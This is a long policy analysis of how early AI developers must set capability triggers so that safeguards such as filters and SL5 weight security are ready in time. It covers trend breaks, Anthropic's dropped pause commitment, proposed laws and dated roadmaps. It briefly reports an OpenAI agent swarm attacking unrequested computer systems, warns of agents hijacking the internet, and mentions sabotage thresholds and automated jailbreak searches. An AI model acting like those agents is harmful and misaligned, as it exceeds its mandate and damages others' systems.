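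One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it released a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep fall came partly from a backlog of research and should slow when the backlog is used up. Anthropic's loss offers some support for this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR found that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

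The break also doesn't show up in measures of what models can do, since neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's bends at the same time. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem. Gains in that skill could have raised benchmark scores in the years when the loss hardly moved. Whatever the reason, the sevenfold figure probably overstates how much faster dangerous capabilities are arriving.

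### What a break does to a trigger

Suppose a developer used OpenAI's old trend to set its trigger to fire 16 months before models reach the risk threshold. That is the total delay for a one-year safeguard. If loss then falls seven times as fast, models reach the threshold in a little over two months, and the safeguard is almost 14 months late.

The table shows what happens if the pace has changed by the time the trigger fires. One row assumes twice the pace, which is close to METR's estimate of how much faster capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing.

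| Actual pace, compared with the forecast | One-year safeguard (16 months in total) | Three-year safeguard (40 months in total) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 8 months late | 20 months late |
| 4 times as fast | 12 months late | 30 months late |
| 7 times as fast | 14 months late | 34 months late |
| 10 times as fast | 14 months late | 36 months late |

Even the mildest break in the table halves the warning time. A break is also more likely to occur before a slow safeguard is ready. If breaks in a developer's trend occur at random, once every three years on average, the chance of at least one is 36 percent over 16 months and 67 percent over 40 months.

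After a break in the trend, forecasters may be able to act before deciding whether to extend the old line or the new one. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 below the best model's current loss. Models would reach it in less than a year at the new, steeper pace and in almost seven years at the old one. If forecasters give the steeper pace a 20 percent chance of lasting another year, the probability of a crossing within 16 months is at least 20 percent. That is already enough to fire a trigger set at 10 percent, whichever pace turns out to hold.

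### Sudden jumps

Some dangerous skills may emerge without usable warning. Many forecasts rely on precursors, easier skills that models are expected to acquire before the dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill may be smaller than expected, so models cross it between two rounds of tests. Or the two skills may appear together, for instance because the same improvement in training causes both.

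Cyber capability came close to the first of these in 2026. OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and the first signs that Astra might be at the Critical level came six months later, in August. A developer that waited for the High rating before starting to build the Critical safeguards would have had those six months, which is less than half the total delay of a one-year safeguard.

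The true gap may differ somewhat, because the evidence about Astra was preliminary and an earlier model might have met the bar for the High label. But this is the first real figure for the time between the two levels in cybersecurity.

### What aid agencies accept before a flood

Waiting makes a forecast more accurate but leaves less time to use it. If capability doubles every four months and the growth errors are those assumed in the earlier example, a forecast made 16 months ahead is typically off by about 4.5 months, and one made 40 months ahead by about 9.5 months. These figures don't account for breaks in the trend.

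Humanitarian organisations face the same choice on a scale of days. The Red Cross and the United Nations have plans under which a flood forecast releases money before the water arrives, so that families can buy food, move their animals or leave. Those involved agree beforehand which forecast will release the money and what the money is for. A forecast made ten days ahead leaves more time than one made three days ahead, but it is wrong more often. The organisations accept that they will sometimes release money for a flood that doesn't come.

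Suppose preparing a district costs $1 million and saves $4 million if there is a flood. Preparing pays off whenever the chance of a flood is above 25 percent. At exactly 25 percent, three out of four alarms are false and the programme still breaks even. A programme with no false alarms would probably miss floods that were worth preparing for.

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are harder to check than the flood forecasts that aid agencies use. Rivers flood repeatedly, so forecasters can compare decades of predictions with actual water levels and adjust the trigger. A given AI capability first appears only once, so nobody can count how often alarms about it are false.

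On the other hand, a false alarm about AI usually wastes less than a false flood alarm. If the flood doesn't come, the food and transport were unnecessary that year, but a developer will still need its safeguards if a dangerous capability comes two years later than forecast. It will have paid for them two years early and may have to replace some parts, such as outdated chips.

### One-year and three-year safeguards

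The same forecasting error can be harmless for a fast safeguard and very harmful for a slow one. Suppose that in December 2026 forecasters expect a dangerous capability in April 2030, 40 months away. A three-year safeguard has to start right away, but a one-year safeguard can wait until December 2028. Now suppose the pace of progress changes immediately, and the developer notices four months later.

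| Pace from December 2026 | Capability arrives | One-year safeguard | Three-year safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | April 2030 | Starts December 2028, ready on time | Starts now, ready on time |
| Twice as fast | August 2028 | Starts April 2027, ready on time | Starts now, 20 months late |
| Half as fast | August 2033 | Starts April 2032, ready on time | Starts now, 40 months early |

The one-year safeguard is on time in every row because the developer can correct the forecast before it has to act. When the pace of progress doubles, the safeguard is ready just in time, and it would be late if the developer took five months to notice the change instead of four. For a safeguard like this, frequent updates help more than an excellent long-range forecast.

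The developer must commit to the three-year safeguard before it can learn that the forecast was wrong. If progress is slow, it can stop after the design stage or delay construction and lose only part of the money, but if progress is fast, it cannot recover the missing 20 months. It should therefore start such a safeguard while early arrival of the dangerous capability still looks fairly unlikely, and expect to start too early more often than too late.

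With a forecast as wrong as the one about the virology test, neither safeguard would be ready in time. If the capability appears within months instead of after five years, a developer that starts building the safeguards the day it finds out will finish one a year late and the other three years late. It would have been just as late with no forecast, as long as it kept testing its models. A forecast that predicts the capability too late does extra harm only if the developer trusts it enough to test less often or to ignore a worrying test result.

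## What happens if the safeguards are not ready?

If a safeguard is unfinished when a model reaches the risk threshold, the developer can wait for it or go ahead without it. Waiting costs the developer time and revenue, while going ahead exposes everyone else to the danger. If the warning is shorter than the total delay T, the months add up like this:

**warning + waiting + exposure = T**

The warning is the time between a model reaching the trigger level and a model reaching the threshold. Suppose the safeguards take 16 months (T) and the warning is 10 months, so the safeguards are six months late. The developer can wait six months, go ahead and accept six months of exposure, or wait two months and accept four months of exposure.

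### What is a promise to stop worth?

A developer that will certainly stop if a safeguard is not ready needs very little warning. If the missing safeguard is a filter, the developer can test the finished model and hold back the release until the filter works, so the trigger can be at the threshold. If it is weight security, the developer has to stop training before the dangerous model exists. It then needs enough warning to run a test and make a decision, which takes four months in the main example, but not to build the safeguard. If capability doubles every four months, the trigger can be at 50 percent of the threshold. Without a promise to stop, the trigger should be at 6 percent for a safeguard that takes twelve months to build and 0.1 percent for one that takes three years.

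As a result, the developer later has to pause for one year or three. If rivals' measured capability doubles every four months, it would grow 8-fold in one year or about 500-fold in three. A company may well break its promise to pause under that pressure, so the promise should be weighted by how likely the company is to keep it.

We can use the rule for forecast-based triggers to calculate how much that is. Suppose that, compared with a month of building too early, a month of exposure is 19 times as bad and a month of waiting is 4 times as bad. The table uses a total delay of 16 months and the wider spread from the earlier example.

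| Chance that the developer really stops | Average cost of a month of lateness | Start building when the probability exceeds | Median date at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 5% | 50 months away |
| 50% | 11.5 | 8% | 42 months away |
| 90% | 5.5 | 15% | 32 months away |
| 100% | 4 | 20% | 29 months away |

A developer that is certain to stop if its safeguards are not ready can start work on them 21 months later than it could otherwise, but only eight months later if there is a 50% chance that it will keep its promise to stop. A developer that withdraws such a promise should therefore set its triggers to fire earlier.

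### The pause commitment and its exceptions

Early safety policies, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, relied heavily on a promise to stop, but the promise had exceptions from the start. In its 2023 post, METR suggested that a developer might continue if the risk from competitors was unacceptable and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

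*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, traces how Anthropic's own exception grew. The first policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the exception applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate.

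Karnofsky, who developed the idea of these policies with METR, says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He expected companies to build safeguards faster because missing a public target would embarrass them. If that was the purpose, the promise had its effect before any deadline arrived, and ASL-3 is some evidence that it worked.

A company can also shorten the delay by changing what counts as finished. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft, and few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning may be right, but the change came so close to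 the deadline that it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic made it because its analysis had improved or because the work was unfinished.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic removed the pause commitment on 24 February 2026 and gave competition as the main reason. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

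Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused, some companies close behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity. He expects that Anthropic would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that falls behind loses influence over the rules.

The argument is strong for safeguards that take a long time to prepare. AISI found that open-weight models were roughly five months behind closed ones in hacking. If Anthropic stopped for a year while other companies kept going, people could probably download a model with the same capability months before Anthropic's safeguard was ready. But the argument assumes that rivals' speed is fixed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates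 the field". If so, a pause by the leader would slow the others somewhat.

Another reason was that no single company could build some safeguards, such as protection against state-backed attackers, in time. Such a daunting goal didn't create the urgency that ASL-3 had. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Anthropic had also never clearly defined the standards for the higher levels, which made it hard to start on them early. It now recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 for the whole industry but does not commit to it unilaterally.

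### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky's other argument applies to almost any trigger whose consequences would hurt the developer. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. That could have badly damaged the company and, he thought, brought the public little benefit. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he did not want to work under that pressure.

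This is one insider's account, and he was arguing for the change, but it fits the incentives. The more a company stands to lose when a trigger fires, the less outsiders can rely on the company to report it. This pressure can have the most effect in what Anthropic called the zone of ambiguity, where tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates the problem, because careful people could disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Since July 2026, one way to meet the threshold has been for AI progress to reach twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must plausibly be a large part of the cause, and further acceleration must look likely. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier pace, but it had a wide range and used a somewhat different baseline. In *We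 Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

Removing the pause makes it easier to admit that a model has crossed the threshold, but the admission protects people less because work can continue afterwards.

### What the critics say

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pause commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, but they doubt that a published risk assessment would, even if it described the danger as unacceptably high. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

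They ended up more positive than they began. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that the extra risk from its models was small even when it wasn't. They preferred dropping the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. If they were right that a pause was unlikely, Anthropic's triggers were already too late before February, because a pause was never likely enough to justify setting them so late.

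Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is mainly about trust. He argues that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, and that breaking it makes later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He now treats the company's policies as statements of intent. He doesn't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break the rule.

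Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, relied on the old policy and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Habryka agrees that the policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should never have published it.

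Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, wrote that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict rules. If the third claim is true, the public may have given up some legal protection in return for a promise that did not last.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He wrote that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He did not accept that the commitments had made regulation less likely, because companies were supposed to try out rules that governments could later adopt. He thought the trial showed that nobody can sensibly set precise thresholds years in advance. His colleague Sam Bowman said the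 company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026.

Chris Painter of METR warned that without a threshold at which work must stop, danger may rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

### What remains of the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research or other strategically important fields. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors at that level can already make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

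Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead lasts only as long as its lead. If it is four months ahead and the safeguard needs another twelve, it has promised to wait at most four months, and development could continue without the safeguard for the other eight. If even one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies.

On 2 April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations, and the July version says it "would strongly consider" doing so. That leaves the company to decide at the time. Anthropic also publishes dated safety goals, but they are not hard commitments.

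The February revision did not move the triggers earlier to compensate. It removed the lower of two AI research thresholds, which a model would reach once it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could sabotage their developer's work, but at that threshold it promises only to describe the risk and its monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges in a policy note that "it may be sensible to add earlier" AI research thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

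### A delay that nobody required

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

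The company chose the right moment, because a delay before training gives time for weight security as well as filters.

The delay also shows that a company may stop without having promised to, which supports Karnofsky's view that rigid commitments are not the only thing that matters. But six weeks is only long enough to finish work that is nearly done, and too short to build a secure data centre. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, but it's doubtful that six weeks would count. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors thought the delay costly.

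### Slowing the whole field

If one company cannot wait alone, governments could slow all of them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like the safeguards, these tools would take time to build.

Amodei took up the idea in September. He was worried by the speed of progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

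Slower progress, like a longer warning, gives developers more time to prepare safeguards. Suppose a critical level is two years away at the current pace. Developers would have to cut the pace by a third to gain one extra year, or by half to gain two. Halving the pace turns a doubling time of four months into eight. The trigger for a safeguard that takes twelve months to prepare can then rise from 6 percent of the threshold to 25 percent.

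In November, Amodei proposed a law with a waiting period before new frontier models can be used to improve later ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### How far would 60 to 90 days go?

A single wait is short compared with the time needed to build most safeguards. The table shows how many waits would add up to each lead time.

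| Safeguard | Lead time | Waits of 60 to 90 days | Waits of 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent steps to protect weights | About 1 year | 4 to 6 | 26 |
| A package like ASL-3 | 20 months | 7 to 10 | 43 |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | 8 to 30 | 52 to 130 |

A wait of this length is better suited to testing and deciding, which together take four months in the main example. Even 14 days might be enough to run one of METR's time-horizon evaluations. In 60 to 90 days, evaluators could also investigate surprising results, and the developer could switch on safeguards it has already built.

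Repeated waits would slow progress more than a single wait. If a company produces a much stronger model every three months, and each model must wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop the next, the cycle lengthens to five or six months. If all progress depended on that cycle, a four-month doubling time would stretch to between 6.7 and 8 months. The trigger for a three-year safeguard would rise from 0.1 percent of the threshold to about 2 or 3 percent, which is still very early.

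That is the best case. Engineers and older models could keep working during the wait, so progress would slow less than this.

### Laws need lead time too

Amodei's waiting period would need a law, and so would many agreements between competitors, since he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how they handle timing.

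- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not fix a date by which a safeguard has to work.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would give time to finish filters but could come too late for weight security.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of the three, this comes closest to slowing progress until safeguards can catch up.

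Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, a delay six to nine times as long as the wait Amodei proposes. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. By then, capability would have grown about tenfold if it doubled every 5.5 months, or more than twentyfold if it doubled every four months.

Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. If it takes 12 months, the danger would arrive in September 2027, ten months before most of the law took effect. Legislators cannot simply remove the 18-month delay, because a regulator has to hire staff and write rules. They could pass the law sooner, or let a simple measure such as a fixed waiting period take effect before the rest.

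New York's RAISE Act requires much less, but it too takes effect more than a year after the governor signed the first version. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison also applies to his own proposal, because a law meant to gain time can't do so until it takes effect.

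### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, asks why companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also thinks the fear of AI is overblown and "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

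Anthropic's six-week delay shows that he is partly right, since the company needed nobody's permission. A longer delay is harder for a company to sustain alone. Liability spares regulators from having to estimate lead times, because a company that expects to pay for damage has its own reason to start work on safeguards early. But courts act after the harm, and no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Because a company can lose only what it owns, it will tend to start too late.

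According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. Writers who want regulation have related worries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks regulation is necessary but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

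The suspicion that a slowdown would favor the leading companies is reasonable. If everyone slows down together, the leader stays in front, and Amodei counts it as an advantage that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a wait before the strongest models can help build the next ones would hold back the leading companies most directly. Rules that require a lot of paperwork are harder on small companies. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by having people with no stake in the companies set the length of the wait and decide which models it covers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have so far met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

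Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

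Lifland's point about China follows from arithmetic. Suppose US companies are five months ahead and cut their pace in half while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after ten months, during which the US companies make five months' worth of progress, so the slowdown gains five months. If the US companies stop completely, the Chinese companies catch up after five months, and the gain is again five months. However much a country slows down, it gains only as much time as its lead, unless its rivals slow down too.

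A five-month lead would be long enough for one of Amodei's waits, or perhaps two, but not for a package of safeguards like ASL-3. The United States would need an agreement with China to gain the years that new chips or secure buildings take, and negotiators would have to start working on it well before the danger arrives.

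## Can safeguards be prepared before any trigger fires?

For most of the slow work, yes. A company can put up a shielded building, order secure chips and vet its staff years before it knows whether it will need them, and leave only a short final step for the trigger to start. The lead time then has two parts, preparation (P) and activation (A):

**L = P + A**

Once preparation is finished, the trigger no longer has to allow time for it, and the total delay T shrinks to E + D + A, where the A is for activation. Hospitals prepare in this way with backup generators, which take months to order and install but start within seconds of a power cut.

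### The six-month goal

The SL5 Task Force is trying to prepare protection against the strongest states in advance. It wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind companies close to fully automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for in-house research than for sales to customers.

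Suppose SL5 takes three years to reach without advance preparation. The table compares the trigger needed in that case with the triggers for a prepared version. As before, capability doubles every four months, and testing and deciding together take four months. The last column uses the earlier example, in which the risk threshold is set at tasks that take a person one working month.

| Work left when the trigger fires | Total delay | Trigger level | Length of task at the trigger |
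|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 40 months | 0.1% | 10 minutes |
| 6 months | 10 months | 18% | 30 hours |
| 3 months | 7 months | 30% | 50 hours |
| 1 month | 5 months | 42% | 70 hours |

With the margin for error from the main example, the trigger for the six-month version falls from 18 to about 4 percent, or roughly seven hours. METR can measure that reliably, unlike the three-year version's trigger, which was half a minute with the same margin. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, so a developer with this threshold should already have activated SL5.

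Preparing safeguards in advance helps a forecast-based trigger as much. If a 10 percent chance of being late is acceptable, the trigger fires when the forecast's median date is 24 months away instead of 97.

The Task Force's goal for activation time has had several versions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, and the institute's staff biography *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three. If activation took only one month, testing and deciding would make up four-fifths of the remaining delay. Monthly tests would then raise the trigger from 42 to 59 percent, though they hardly help a three-year safeguard.

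The six months also start only when a company decides to activate SL5, and the draft standard lets each company choose which capability requires it. Managers may hesitate, because activation would move researchers onto a network without outside connections and probably slow them down. If the decision takes six months instead of one, the trigger has to drop from 18 percent of the threshold to 7 percent.

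The Task Force's team has since become an independent organisation. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, it is building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies and wants to measure how much isolation reduces researchers' productivity. The team thinks the world will need this technology within one to two years, which could be before SL5 is available. The Institute for Security and Technology also expects automated AI research to arrive before SL5 on the default path.

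Companies' security also needs to improve a great deal. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, recounts a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 citing security reviews that put both companies at or just below SL3. That rating is close to Thiergart's guess from May 2025. Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the reviews and says RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's August risk report treated state-backed attackers with novel methods as outside what its safeguards cover. If both estimates are about right, the companies improved little in 19 months and need to rise two levels in the next two or three years.

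### Nevo's national programme

Nevo argued in 2025 that the US government should build the option through a two-to-three-year programme led from the White House. He divided the work into five parts.

| Part | Examples of the work | Who would lead or fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code AI companies depend on, rewrite insecure parts, prove critical parts correct | National Security Agency, the defence research agency DARPA |
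| Hardware | Develop tamper-resistant components, map suppliers, perhaps stockpile critical parts | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department |
| People | Screen staff with sensitive access, protect them from threats and extortion | The federal cybersecurity agency CISA, with the agency that vets government staff |
| Facilities | Feasibility study, small pilots, then full-scale data centres | Defense and Energy Departments |
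| Security operations | Quarterly attack exercises against important AI systems, intelligence on threats | National Security Agency, Cyber Command, CIA |

His main argument for preparing without activating is that it does not slow AI down. Companies can keep working as they do now until somebody decides that a model needs the protection.

Nevo wants public money because companies bear only a small part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't. The government would own the full-scale data centres, the part that costs tens of billions of dollars, and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo does not estimate the cost of the other four parts or propose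 how to split the cost of construction.

The small pilots could also be used in an emergency to secure a model that turns out, after training, to need strong protection. Activation would then mostly mean moving the weights, although a spy could already have copied them during training. The SL5 design that RAND published in August 2026 would suit such a pilot because it covers only running finished models.

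Since then, the government has mostly worked on standards. The White House's AI Action Plan called for new standards for high-security AI data centres, and *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, announced a July workshop on them. The agenda (NIST, 2026) scheduled Thiergart to present the SL5 standard, RAND to present a standard for SL3, and the government's AI testing centre to present its own framework. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first draft from the same month, analyses threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations.

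IAPS's *After Mythos*, a 2026 think-tank paper, still calls for a small pilot to test whether advanced security is feasible and what it costs. Such a pilot was an early step in Nevo's plan, so a programme meant to last two to three years seems to have hardly begun.

### Dates in place of triggers

A company can also set a deadline for preparing safeguards, without waiting for a trigger. Anthropic (2026) does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that it began in February 2026, the month it dropped its pause commitment. Many of the goals require different departments to work together, and Anthropic hopes that public deadlines will act as a "forcing function", as it thinks the ASL-3 requirement did. It also hopes other developers will publish their own goals.

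Anthropic set these dates partly because it thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. However, its broadest security goal, fixing a long list of weaknesses across the company, is due on 1 July 2027. If automated research arrives in February, that work would finish about five months after it.

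### The roadmap's record in 2026

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the earlier wording of each goal with its target date, so outsiders can check what changed.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on rules for keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Choose and begin long-range security research | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
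| First phase of research on extreme security, including isolated networks | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its AI should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, retired on 19 October |
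| Automated search for jailbreaks that outperforms human participants | 1 January 2027 | Met 6 October, almost three months early |

This is a fairly good record, but the delayed item is the one that matters most for lead time. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase of the security research was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to free people for the broader security fixes. That may well have been the right choice, since the fixes protect its current models. But if capability doubles every four months, it more than doubles during such a delay.

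In the same update, Anthropic wrote that after its first discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI may arrive. If they aren't feasible in that time, the SL5 Task Force has a serious problem, because its whole design depends on one.

By October, Anthropic had built small-scale versions of its main research systems under extreme security and run work on them to see how much productivity it would lose. It had looked into which systems would take longest to adapt to operating without outside connections. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun installing them, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The October update does not repeat or withdraw the doubt from May.

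Anthropic did not publish how many months the slowest systems would take. It reasonably leaves some details out of the public roadmap so that attackers learn less about its defences. But anyone setting a trigger for SL5 needs those lead times, and Anthropic could perhaps share them with independent evaluators in confidence.

### How a dated goal differs from a trigger

| | Dated goal | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
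| What starts the work | The company sets the goal | A test result or forecast reaches the trigger level |
| Time lost to testing and deciding | None, once the goal is set | Four months in the main example |
| If AI progress speeds up | The date stays the same unless the company moves it | It fires sooner |
| If AI progress slows down | The safeguard is ready early | It fires later, which saves money |
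| If the company misses it | The company explains itself and may set a new date | The company delays the model, or goes ahead without the safeguard |

A fixed date doesn't respond to progress. Suppose a company aims to finish a safeguard by January 2028 because it expects a dangerous capability then. If the pace of AI progress doubles in January 2027, the capability arrives in July 2027, and a team that finishes on schedule is six months late. A measured trigger would have fired earlier without anyone revising the plan, but still too late for a safeguard that takes three years to prepare.

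Missing a date also has milder consequences. Under its old policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked a required safeguard. Under the roadmap, if it misses a date, it adds an entry to a public list of updates. It describes its goals as "subject to change", but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it failed to meet them.

Dates therefore suit preparation, which shouldn't wait for evidence, and triggers suit activation, which is expensive and needs a reason. A company could set a date for having SL5 ready and a capability level for switching it on. It would also need a rule, missing from the roadmap, for moving the date forward when forecasts change.

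### Can AI build safeguards faster?

AI can already speed up some of the testing. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find jailbreaks in its classifiers. From 20 April to 11 September 2026, it ran bounties on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, then gave an automated system the same task. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of classifiers, for 24 pairs in total. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

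A team that builds a filter attacks it, repairs it and attacks it again. If the filter needs six rounds, each with six weeks of attacks and two weeks of repairs, the work takes 48 weeks. If the attacks in each round take two days instead, the work takes about 14 weeks. Faster attacks therefore greatly shorten the lead time of a safeguard when that time consists mainly of such rounds.

Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself, and it covers only one kind of safeguard. The result is also partly bad news, because if an AI system can find in two days what takes skilled people weeks, attackers with a similar system can too, and a filter will need repairs more often after it is switched on. Anthropic is also working to automate investigations of suspected attacks by January 2027.

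Faster testing does much less to speed up a secure data centre. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that a site's returns depend above all on how soon it gets power, and that permits and queues for grid connections can delay this. An owner could avoid the queue by building a gas plant, but the think tank IFP notes that the largest turbine manufacturer is reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Many other critical parts are on back order for years, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. AI may help draw up plans and fill in permit applications, but it cannot make concrete set sooner or move a site up the grid queue.

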